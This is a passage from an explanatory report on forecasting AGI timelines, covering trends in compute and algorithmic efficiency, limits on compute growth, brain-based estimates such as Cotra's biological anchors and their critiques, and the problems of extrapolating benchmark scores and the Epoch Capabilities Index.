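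Gundlach and colleagues then compared transformers with LSTMs, the older networks that transformers replaced. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better one. The advantage grows with scale and, by extrapolation, reaches several hundredfold for training runs the size of 2023's. They estimate a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold from 2012 to 2023, or 2.1 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from two changes, the switch to transformers and the switch to Chinchilla's balance of parameters and data.

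The measured rate of progress depends on what a forecaster compares new models with. In one projection, a company invents nothing new but keeps training the same mixture-of-experts design with more and more compute. The design's efficiency improves by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only a developer with enough compute to exploit them, so capabilities eventually stagnate if compute stops growing.

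The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. Gundlach and colleagues trained their LSTMs with less than 10^17 FLOP and extrapolated to budgets about 100,000 times larger. They also ran no experiments on data, which may matter more than anything they tested. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) compares model designs and public training sets from 2019 with those of the mid-2020s, and attributes more of the improvement to the data than to the designs. Nobody yet knows how much the gains from better data also depend on scale.

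*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) used a different method and also found that compute matters most at the frontier. It analysed the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge and reasoning. Between early 2023 and late 2024, progress shared by the whole field cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5, or a factor of roughly 3.5 per year. But compute explained 80–90% of the performance of the best models.

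That share may be too high. It is based on a nearly 5,000-fold rise in frontier training compute between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5. Llama 2 70B used about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, so GPT-4.5 would have needed around 4 × 10^27, eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a later model. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute.

In the earlier example, if algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth, then a fall in compute growth from 4.5 to 1.5 times a year also reduces algorithmic gains from 3 to about 1.35 times a year. Effective compute then only doubles each year, and a ten-thousandfold gain takes 13 years instead of 6.1.

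### What could limit growth?

In 2024, Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI studied whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. They concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by then, and that power and chip production were the tightest limits. A run of that size would use 400 times Grok 4's compute. Starting from Grok 4, training compute would reach that level in spring 2029 if it grew 5 times a year, in early 2030 at 3.6 times a year, and at the start of 2032 at 2.5 times a year, the current rate for new chips.

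Electricity supply has not stopped growth so far. The largest data centres now draw close to a gigawatt, about as much as a million American homes, and the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. New sites of that size take about two years to build, so companies have to commit to them well before they know how useful the next models will be.

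The largest known site is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The whole site could do about 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP in nine months at 40% of its peak speed. A training run of that size started in November 2026 would finish in August 2027, almost exactly when the fivefold trend reaches that size. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. A nine-month run started there that month would finish about seven months behind the trend. To stay on the trend, companies would have to build larger sites or split a run between several.

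Chip production is a tighter constraint. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the shortage in 2025 was in high-bandwidth memory and in packaging, the step that joins memory and processor into one unit, rather than in the processors themselves. Growth in the computing power of new chips has dropped from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5 times a year. It may be slowing further, but Epoch AI notes that the signs of this are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation. Output can still jump, as it did when Broadcom's shipments of Google's AI chips doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026.

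OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to outgrow chip production because they use a small share of the world's operating AI compute, probably 15–20% at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's stock tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, they could grow only about as fast as the world's stock.

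That would make money a much harder limit. Spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. For compute to keep growing fourfold a year while chips improve by 49% a year, spending would have to grow 2.7-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would pass $7 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the whole economy.

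Financing is easier in the short term. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind computing infrastructure that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. About $34.5 billion of it pays for Google's chips. Broadcom, which profits from the sale of those chips, guarantees most of that debt. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on the largest guaranteed portion but wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that has no guarantee and ranks last for repayment. So investors will lend tens of billions, still well short of trillions, against an AI company's future revenue, mostly when a richer company shares the risk. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the big cloud companies' investment at nearly $700 billion for 2026, and these companies were on course to spend more than their operating cash flow by the third quarter.

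Training text may run short at about the same time. Epoch AI has put the stock of high-quality text at about 300 trillion tokens and expected developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032, according to the Longterm Wiki. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained once on all of it would have 15 trillion parameters and need

6 × 15 trillion × 300 trillion = 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP

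The fivefold trend reaches that level around the start of 2028. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need about 800 trillion tokens. Developers can repeat text, generate more with existing models, or put more of their compute into reinforcement learning, so a shortage of text is unlikely to stop growth completely. But each FLOP may produce less improvement than it did when fresh text was plentiful.

### How much would a slowdown delay AGI?

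Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated the effect on METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete. They assume that the horizon depends on effective compute, and that algorithmic progress comes from experiments, which also need compute. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon and compute both grew exponentially. Given those assumptions, this implies a simple rule:

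growth rate of horizon = constant × growth rate of compute

If compute growth halves, time-horizon growth also halves, because developers can do only smaller training runs and fewer experiments than they could have under the old trend.

To test part of this, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family were trained in nearly the same way, so differences in horizon should come mainly from compute. Ten times the training compute was associated with a horizon about 2.8 times as long, and the relationship was fairly steady over a ten-thousandfold range of compute, with some levelling off at the top.

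They then applied the rule to OpenAI's own spending projections from 2025, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. This slowdown would delay the point at which AI completes month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown starts. If the levelling off is real and continues, the delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability grows from two years to seven.

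The weakest assumption is that research depends only on compute. Accounting for human researchers changes little, since halving compute growth would still reduce horizon growth by about 45%. But AI systems that could find better algorithms without more computing power would break the rule, and Whitfill and colleagues exclude that possibility from the start. Their choice has some historical support. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, written by a University of Chicago team and published by Epoch AI, found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

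Others reply that reinforcement learning can make up for slower growth in pretraining. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, SemiAnalysis agrees with Nesov that OpenAI kept reusing one pretrained model, and attributes 18 months of gains entirely to later training. The horizon trend also gives this reply some support. METR measured a doubling time of seven months for 2019 to 2025, and the AI Futures Project's more recent estimate is four months. OpenAI's compute growth did not accelerate nearly as much, so something other than total compute probably contributed.

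A company can increase its compute for reinforcement learning very quickly only while that compute is a small part of its budget. Once it is a large part, it can't grow much faster than the budget. Some of the gain may also be hard to repeat. Ho's survey of the evidence estimates that early reasoning models improved on science and maths tests by about as much as they would have with ten times the training compute. Ordinary compute growth, at five times a year, provides a tenfold increase in 17 months.

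## What can a comparison with the human brain tell us?

To predict from compute trends when AGI will arrive, a forecaster needs to estimate how much compute AGI would require, as well as how fast compute is growing. Nobody has an AGI to measure, so forecasters have tried since at least the 1980s to derive the requirement from the human brain, the only known example of this kind of general intelligence.

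### Neurons, synapses and parameters

The simplest way to compare a language model with the brain is to count their parts. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, the cells that carry most of its signals. Each neuron has 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, the junctions through which one neuron affects another. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, puts the total number of synapses at 10^14 to 10^15. A model's parameters correspond more closely to synapses than to neurons. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, which is more than the brain's number of neurons but 570 to 5,700 times fewer than its number of synapses. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, has about 36 to 360 times fewer than the brain has synapses.

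Synapses and parameters play similar roles. When the voltage across a neuron's membrane reaches a certain level, the cell fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels to its synapses, where it can release chemicals that raise or lower the next cell's voltage. Neuroscientists often summarise the expected size of this effect in one number, the synaptic weight. A parameter likewise sets how strongly one unit of a network affects another, and learning changes both kinds of number. They may also need similar precision. One study that Carlsmith cites found that a synapse stores at least 4.7 bits, and Moonshot stores K3's parameters in 4 bits each.

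The similarity is only rough, though. A spike's effect rises and fades over some milliseconds, so the combined effect of several spikes depends on whether they arrive together. Transmission is also partly random. At some synapses a spike triggers the release of chemicals less than 10% of the time, and at others more than 90%. Neurons also exchange signals that bypass synapses, such as chemicals that diffuse through the surrounding tissue.

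Brains and artificial networks also learn differently. In the brain, each synapse changes according to the recent activity of the cells on either side of it, neurons adjust how readily they fire, and synapses grow and die. In an artificial network, a separate program calculates every adjustment during training, which normally ends before the developer releases the model.

Neurons in the brain also fire much less often than they could. Some can fire more than 100 times a second, but Carlsmith thinks the average is between 0.1 and 1 spikes per second, mainly because spikes use so much energy. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. GPT-3, by contrast, used all its parameters on every token.

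It also needed far more text than a person does. Someone reading three or four words a second, without sleeping, would take about 2,000 years to get through its 300 billion training tokens. Children also learn from sight, sound and touch, so text isn't a full measure of their experience, but they clearly learn language from far fewer words.

We therefore can't easily know what to expect when a model has as many parameters as the brain has synapses, which could be soon. Nesov estimates that the largest practical model in 2028 would have 200 trillion parameters, which is within the range for synapses. Even a complete map of connections may explain little about behaviour. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their wiring since 1986, but as of 2020 they hadn't built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations.

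### How fast is a brain?

In 1988, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec tried to estimate how much computing it would take to match the human brain. He started with the retina, whose function is relatively well understood, and estimated that a computer would need about a billion calculations per second to do the same job. He then scaled up to the whole brain. Carlsmith gives the result as 10^14 calculations per second, while the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, gives it as 10^13. Moravec expected supercomputers to be fast enough by about 2010, and human-level AI to arrive around the same time.

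Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, estimated that the human brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, based on 100 trillion connections that each perform 200. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed in 2023.

Moravec's prediction failed even though computers reached the power he thought necessary. By 2020 the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku could do 4 × 10^17 FLOP per second, at least 4,000 times his estimate for the brain. Kurzweil was too optimistic about how much computing power $1,000 would buy. In 2020 a chip costing about $10,000 did 10^14 FLOP per second, so $1,000 bought roughly 10^13. To meet his forecast, that figure would have had to grow 2,000-fold in three years. He also assumed that every connection in the brain works at close to a neuron's top speed. At the firing rates Carlsmith considers likely, the same 100 trillion connections would carry only 10^13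 to 10^14 spikes per second.

Carlsmith was working at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, and consulted more than 30 experts. He compared four ways of estimating the brain's speed, and gave most weight to one that adds up its signals:

10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second

In the simplest model, a spike adds the synaptic weight to the next cell's voltage, which takes one FLOP. Carlsmith's full range for the brain is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. The top end allows 100 FLOP per spike to cover timing, learning and computing whether each neuron fires.

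Another method, Moravec's, is to find a part of the brain whose work a computer can already do and scale up to the whole brain. Carlsmith trusts this less, because the retina may be unlike the rest of the brain and nobody knows exactly what the visual cortex is doing. Physics also sets an upper limit, because erasing a bit of information uses a minimum amount of energy. A brain running on 20 watts therefore can't erase more than about 2 × 10^22 bits per second. The research group AI Impacts compared how quickly brains and computers move information and got 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second, an estimate Carlsmith had not vetted.

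Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough to match the brain on cognitive tasks, and gave less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10^21. The estimate depends heavily on how much biological detail matters. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated in 2008 that simulating the brain molecule by molecule would take 10^43 FLOP per second. Neuroscientists can't yet say how much detail is needed, and better instruments might not be enough to find out. Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor, in which they could observe everything, and still couldn't give a meaningful account of how it processed information. Carlsmith also warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures.

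He estimates how much computing power would be enough, which may be far more than the minimum. He compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when you have only one old bridge to study. If it contains 100,000 bricks, you know that 100,000 are enough, but a better design might need far fewer. He also assumes that the computer has enough memory, that its parts can exchange data quickly enough, and that somebody already has the right software.

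If 10^15 is right, hardware with the raw speed of a brain is now common. A single Nvidia H100 chip does about that much, so the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 had the combined speed of 20 million brains. (Their energy use is much worse. A data centre that draws a gigawatt uses as much power as 50 million brains.)

### From running a brain to training one

Developers create AI systems by training them, which usually takes much more compute than running them. Carlsmith mentions an image-recognition network that needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture but took a billion times as much to train.

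Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra estimated in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) when developers would be able to afford enough compute to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. This milestone differs from AGI because it concerns AI's effects rather than its abilities, though people often quote the forecast as one for AGI.

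The first step was to estimate how much compute the training would take with the algorithms of 2020. Cotra had no direct way to find out, so she used six rough answers, each based on the brain or its history. These are the biological anchors. Epoch AI, in a 2022 summary of the report, gives their medians and the weight Cotra put on each:

| Anchor | Basis | Training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
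| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-like network, 1 to 1,000 seconds of data per example | 10^32 | 15% |
| Medium horizon | The same, up to about 12 days per example | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same, up to about 32 years per example | 10^37 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | All computation by animals since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

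The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six are much too low.

The three horizon anchors carry 65% of the weight. For these, Cotra assumed that a transformative model would do about as much computing as a brain per "subjective second", the time a model takes to process as much data as a person takes in during one second. For text, that is three or four words. She estimated the model's number of parameters from the ratio of parameters to computing in existing networks, and used scaling laws to estimate how many training examples it would need. Then

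training compute = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per example × number of examples

Cotra called the middle term the effective horizon length, which is roughly how much data a model must process before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. That might be a single sentence for a true-or-false question, while for a skill like running a company, the results of a decision might take months to appear. Cotra considered horizons from one second to a billion seconds, and thought the horizon length was the largest source of uncertainty in the forecast.

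For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time and that each computed about as much as a nematode worm. The genome anchor also assumes slow feedback, with years of data per example, but its model has far fewer parameters to adjust than a typical network with a brain's processing power.

The second step was to estimate when developers could afford all this. Cotra extended three trends:

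- Better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years, up to a limit that depended on the anchor.
- The price of compute would halve every 2.5 years and level off once it had fallen about a millionfold.
- Spending on a training run would rise quickly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest country's GDP.

Cotra combined the anchors with these trends and estimated about an 8% chance that developers could afford to train transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. She chose 2050 as a round median. When she posted the draft for comment, she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux" and that many inputs hadn't been determined precisely.

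### Testing the lifetime anchor

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to check against events. With Carlsmith's central estimate, a brain's total computation by its early thirties is

10^15 FLOP per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

Google passed that by 2022 with PaLM, a language model that took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, as Epoch AI points out. AGI did not follow, and GPT-4, released in 2023, scores only 27 out of 100 on Hendrycks and colleagues' test. Training Grok 4 took 500 times as much compute as this estimate for a human lifetime. Even if the brain does 10^17 FLOP per second, the top of Carlsmith's range, a lifetime comes to 10^26 FLOP, which Grok 4 also passed.

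So a training run doesn't automatically produce AGI once it uses as much computation as a human brain does while growing up. But that much compute might still be enough with a much better learning algorithm, since it seems to be enough for people. The comparison also makes the brain look like a more efficient learner than it is, because a newborn already has structures that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years.

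Cotra didn't expect 10^24 FLOP to be enough either. She started this anchor at about 10^27 and settled on a median of 10^28, partly because the things people build are often less efficient than their natural counterparts. The anchor assumes 2020 algorithms, so whether anyone has passed 10^28 depends on how much algorithms have improved since then. Grok 4 came out five years later. If the compute required had halved every 2.5 years, Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP would be equivalent to four times as much in 2020, or 2 × 10^27, which is still short of the anchor. If algorithms had become three times as efficient every year, it would be equivalent to 243 times as much, or 1.2 × 10^29, about twelve times the anchor.

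### How one input moved the date

By 2022 Cotra had brought her own median forward to 2040. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander (2026) finds that most of her report's framework held up but that its dates now look about twenty years too late. He draws on a 2025 audit by John Crox, who compared the report's inputs with newer data from Epoch AI.

Spending and chip prices had stayed fairly close to Cotra's forecasts. The big error was in algorithms, which she had expected to improve by about 30% a year. The newer estimate was 200%, meaning that efficiency tripled each year. Cotra had written that, of her four main inputs, algorithmic progress was the one she had "spent the least time thinking about". Her main source was a study of image recognition by Hernandez and Brown, who found that the compute needed to match a 2012 network halved every 16 months, a gain of 68% a year.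 She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can aim directly at a narrow test but not at something so broad.

The next table gives the year a training run would reach each anchor, starting from Grok 4 in July 2025. The first column uses Cotra's trends, which together multiply effective compute by about 2.5 a year after 2025. The second uses the rates from Crox's audit, a factor of 3.6 a year for compute and 3 for algorithms, which together multiply effective compute by about 10.7 a year.

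| Anchor | Cotra's rates | Crox's rates |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2027 | already passed |
| Short horizon | 2037 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2040 | 2029 |
| Medium horizon | 2043 | 2030 |
| Long horizon | 2050 | 2033 |
| Evolution | 2060 | 2037 |

Both columns ignore limits on money, chips and algorithmic gains, so neither is a forecast. Cotra included such limits, which helps explain why her median was later than the first column suggests. The table still shows why the growth rate mattered so much. The long-horizon anchor needs more than 300 times as much compute as the medium-horizon one, which adds about six years at Cotra's rates or two and a half at Crox's. Switching from her rates to his brings the medium-horizon date forward by 13 years.

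The faster rates may not last. Suppose a developer carries out a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP at the start of 2030, the size Sevilla and colleagues considered feasible. If algorithms improve threefold a year from 2020 onwards, that run would be equivalent to about 7 × 10^33 FLOP in 2020, enough to pass the genome anchor but not the medium-horizon one. At Gundlach and colleagues' rate of 2.1 times a year, it would be equivalent to 2 × 10^32 FLOP and pass only the lifetime and short-horizon anchors.

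Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of the model, which added the effect of AI speeding up its own development, had a median of 2043. Alexander reports that it gives 2030 with the newer inputs. Some of that shift occurred because Crox also estimated how much AI research 2024 systems could already automate.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had noticed a related problem two years after the original report. Cotra had used single rates of improvement for compute prices and algorithmic efficiency instead of ranges, which made the forecast too confident. According to Alexander, it gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as today's typical median.

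Alexander also thinks the short-horizon anchor has been ruled out, since AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds and METR has measured horizons of hours. But METR's horizon concerns what a trained model can do, while Cotra's concerns feedback during training, and the two can be very different. Models pretrained with feedback on every token now complete tasks that take experts hours. If anything, this supports the short-horizon anchor, although reinforcement learning, which gives much rarer feedback, also contributed to this ability.

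### Is the brain the right thing to measure?

Yudkowsky rejects the whole approach. He argues that the date of AGI depends on how much compute is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much compute it takes to build one with that knowledge. Forecasters have a graph of the first but nothing comparable for the other two. He thinks a comparison with the brain can't supply the missing information, because evolution and engineers use computation in completely different ways.

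Yudkowsky notes that the brain runs on about 20 watts. Nobody would forecast AGI for the year when technology could supply a computer with 20 watts, because people know that brains and chips use energy very differently. He thinks a forecast based on the brain's computation would look just as silly if anyone understood how brains and future AGIs compute. One known difference is that neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so the brain has to do enormous numbers of slow steps in parallel, while a chip can do billions of steps one after another. A chip may therefore need much less computation than a brain for some tasks.

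Yudkowsky also uses a historical example to test the idea that better algorithms steadily reduce the compute a task requires. If they had halved it every two or three years, a programmer with only the methods of 2006 should have been able to match AlphaGo, DeepMind's professional-level Go program from the mid-2010s, with 8 to 16 times as much compute. He finds that absurd. His example is a serious problem for the biological anchors, which convert everything into 2020 FLOP. Some inventions may make a task possible that older methods couldn't manage with any realistic amount of compute, and then one period's FLOP can't be meaningfully converted into another's.

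The watt analogy is less convincing. Models improve fairly predictably with more training compute, while more power helps mainly because it allows more computation. Compute is therefore a sensible quantity to track, but that doesn't mean AGI will arrive when compute reaches the brain's level.

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, who helped lead Open Philanthropy, offers a more limited defence of the method. He agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard but still finds it useful for setting rough bounds. If training a huge brain-like network by brute force would work, and developers will be able to afford it by 2050, then AGI should arrive by about 2050, either by that route or by a cheaper one found first. The date is a soft upper limit, and a new kind of AI would only bring AGI sooner.

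This depends on brute force working at all. Yudkowsky doubted that it would, and suspected in 2021 that scaling up GPT-3's exact design would bring little progress beyond something like GPT-4. Models have since gone far beyond GPT-4, but developers also added reinforcement learning and long reasoning, so this progress doesn't show what scaling alone would have achieved. Alexander sees no change since 2020 big enough to count as a new paradigm, which favours Karnofsky. Yudkowsky looks better on timing, because he expected AI sooner than Cotra did. Alexander's earlier essay *Biological Anchors* notes that Yudkowsky gave the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

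The evolution anchor is a weaker upper limit than its size suggests. It includes the computation in animals' brains but not the computation needed to simulate a world for them to live in. If rerunning evolution required a detailed world, the total could be much higher than 10^41.

Kokotajlo argued in 2021 that the brain's intricacy is very little evidence that AGI will be hard to build, because evolution often produces intricate designs where a crude one would do. He used birds and planes to answer people who think AGI must be far away because the brain is so complex, mysterious and efficient. Birds have the same qualities. They repair themselves and manoeuvre better than any early plane, and engineers in 1900 only partly understood how they flew. Engineers still built working planes once engines delivered enough power for their weight. On this view, enough compute could make AGI possible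 in the same way.

The analogy between birds and planes works well against the claim that AI must copy the brain, but less well for predicting when AGI will arrive. Aircraft designers could calculate how much power a given weight needed to stay in the air, and nobody can do the equivalent calculation for intelligence. A plane also doesn't need to land on a branch or find its own food, whereas an AGI has to do nearly everything a capable person can do, including the things that current designs do badly.

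The brain comparison has held up best as an upper bound on the compute AGI needs, which is a weaker claim than Cotra's original dates. It can't show how much compute will produce AGI, because the six anchors span 13 orders of magnitude and training runs have already passed the most literal one without producing it. But it is a good reason to doubt that AGI needs more compute than anyone could afford this century. A person learns to do nearly everything on the list with perhaps 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP and very little text. Developers can already afford more than that, so a better way of learning could bring AGI without another large increase in compute.

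## What do benchmark scores measure?

Many forecasters prefer to extrapolate benchmark scores because they measure what AI systems can do, while compute trends describe only what developers put into them. But a score can't rise past 100%, and a high score is evidence of ability only on the kind of question in the benchmark.

### Why raw scores are hard to extrapolate

OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, solved 1% of the problems in FrontierMath. GPT-5 solved 27% in August 2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) recalls forecasting that month that the best score would be 32% at the end of 2026. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

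A straight line through the scores of o1-mini and GPT-5 rises 29 points a year and reaches 94% in December 2027, more than a year late. Scores usually follow an S-curve instead. They rise slowly while models can solve only the easiest questions, quickly through the middle, and slowly again when only the hardest are left. To straighten the curve, a forecaster can convert each score p into log-odds:

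log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

The log-odds of 1%, 27% and 94% are −4.6, −1.0 and 2.75. A straight line through the first two values reaches the third in July 2026, which is about right. But it's easy to pick a good method after the fact, and this one is very sensitive to low scores, which depend on only a few questions. With a different reasoning setting, o1-mini scored 2%, and starting from that score moves the date to October.

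Todd blames the slow forecast partly on not appreciating that a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. In log-odds, those steps are 0.7 and 0.8, while a rise from 10% to 12% is only 0.2.

Once the best models get nearly everything right, a test is saturated and can't measure further progress. On GSM8K, an older set of school-level word problems, Meta's LLaMA-7B scored 11% in February 2023, and GPT-4 scored 92% less than three weeks later. GPT-4o mini, released sixteen months after GPT-4, scored 91%. But GPT-4 scored just 1% on a mock version of AIME, a harder American high-school mathematics competition. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so forecasters have only a short trend to work with.

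Scores can also rise for reasons other than ability. If test questions leak into the training data, which researchers call contamination, a model may remember the answers. Suppose a model can solve 40% of a test's questions and has also memorised the answers to a random fifth of them. It scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 52%. The extra 12 points equal about six weeks of progress at the pace of the FrontierMath trend. A leak of that size would badly distort a comparison between two models released in the same month, but it would distort a trend over several years less, unless leaks were getting worse. Epoch AI reduces the risk by scoring models on FrontierMath questions that it keeps private.

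Even when a benchmark's questions are private, developers can train on similar ones. Epoch AI warns that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, and finds some evidence that those of open-weight models do this more aggressively than those of closed models. If so, the gap in capability between open and closed models is larger than the gap in their scores.

### Putting many tests on one scale

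To follow progress for longer than one test lasts, Epoch AI combines about 40 benchmarks in the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method comes from item response theory, which exam designers use to compare people who sat different papers. It assumes that

expected score = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty))

where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x) is an S-curve that runs from 0 to 1. Each model has one ability, which is its index score. Each benchmark has a difficulty, the ability at which a model would score 50%, and a slope, which is lower if the questions vary more in difficulty. Epoch AI estimates all of these numbers together by finding the values that best fit the observed scores.

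The fit works because many models take more than one test. For example, suppose two tests each have a slope of 0.2, and one model scores 88% on the easier test and 12% on the harder one. Those scores have log-odds of 2 and −2, so the tests are 4 ÷ 0.2 = 20 points apart in difficulty. If the easier test has a difficulty of 130, the harder one has a difficulty of 150 and the model has an ability of 140. An old model that scored 50% on the easier test would then have an ability of 130, and a new model that scored 50% on the harder test would have an ability of 150, even if the two never answered the same questions.

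Only differences between scores matter, so Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Its data from 2025 give an idea of what other values mean:

| Model | Index | GSM8K | Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 96 | 11% | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 126 | 92% | 1% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 134 | – | 9% | 2% |
| o1-mini | 137 | – | 47% | 1% |
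| GPT-5 | 150 | – | 91% | 27% |

A gain of one point multiplies the odds of success by e^slope. GPT-5 is 13 points above o1-mini and scored 91% on the mock AIME, compared with 47% for o1-mini, which implies a slope of about 0.19. With a slope of 0.2, a gain of 14 points, roughly a year's progress at the recent rate, multiplies the odds by 16. This raises a score of 6% to 50%, or a score of 50% to 94%. So a test on which the best model scores 50% can be nearly useless a year later.

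The index has risen in a fairly straight line since late 2024, but this doesn't mean that AI progress is linear. Epoch AI could have defined ability as e^(0.2 × index) instead. Ability would then grow 16-fold a year, and the new scale would fit the same benchmark scores equally well. We can't tell from the scores which scale is right, because they don't fix the size of a unit of ability. A gentle upward or downward bend is therefore not very informative, since a different scale could remove it. An abrupt change of slope is more informative because it would remain if the scale were smoothly stretched.

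### The speed-up after 2024

Epoch AI has found such a change. It first estimated that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the finding by fitting eight kinds of curve to early data and checking how well each predicted later results. It did this for four measures: the index, METR's time horizon, a combined mathematics score, and a programming test called WeirdML.

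For the first three, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. After a one-off jump, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as the others. In Epoch AI's latest fit, the jump in September 2024 is about five points, which is most of a year's progress at the old rate of six points a year.

The evidence that progress sped up is stronger than the evidence for any particular rate. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the two lines, and the line for models without reasoning is fitted to only ten models. WeirdML scores showed no acceleration. That test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't focused on in reinforcement learning. The researchers also had only a year of earlier WeirdML data, so they could easily have missed a change.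 The three measures that did show acceleration mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best, so progress elsewhere may not have accelerated as much.

The speed-up also happened at different times at different companies. In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a LessWrong thread, nostalgebraist points out that the 2024 change came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled too, but only in late 2025. If each company gets one doubling when it starts using large-scale reinforcement learning, forecasters should extend the new rate and not expect it to keep doubling. Others attribute Anthropic's later change to AI helping with AI development, which could speed up progress again.

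Extending the current line gives an index score of about 170 at the start of 2027, with a 90% prediction interval of 166 to 176. The highest score in Epoch AI's data from September 2026 was 162, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which came out in June. No model released in the following two months scored higher, but two months is too short to suggest that the trend has ended.

It's hard to turn this into a date for AGI, because nobody knows which index score would correspond to AGI. The trend also depends on the choice of tests. Anthropic has its own version of the index. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that it differs from Epoch AI's because it contains more coding and agent tasks, while Epoch AI's depends more on mathematics at the top end.

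### Pretraining loss as an alternative

Researchers can also track progress without test questions by measuring how well a model predicts text. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) proposed studying abilities as a function of pretraining loss instead of model size or compute. Companies rarely published their models' pretraining losses until late 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic did so within two weeks of each other. Both wanted a shared measure that could help developers agree on limits to the pace of AI progress.

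In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), writing for OpenAI, where he is chief scientist, argues that developers should track how good a model is at prediction, because most AI methods harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a huge body of data. One measure of this is perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

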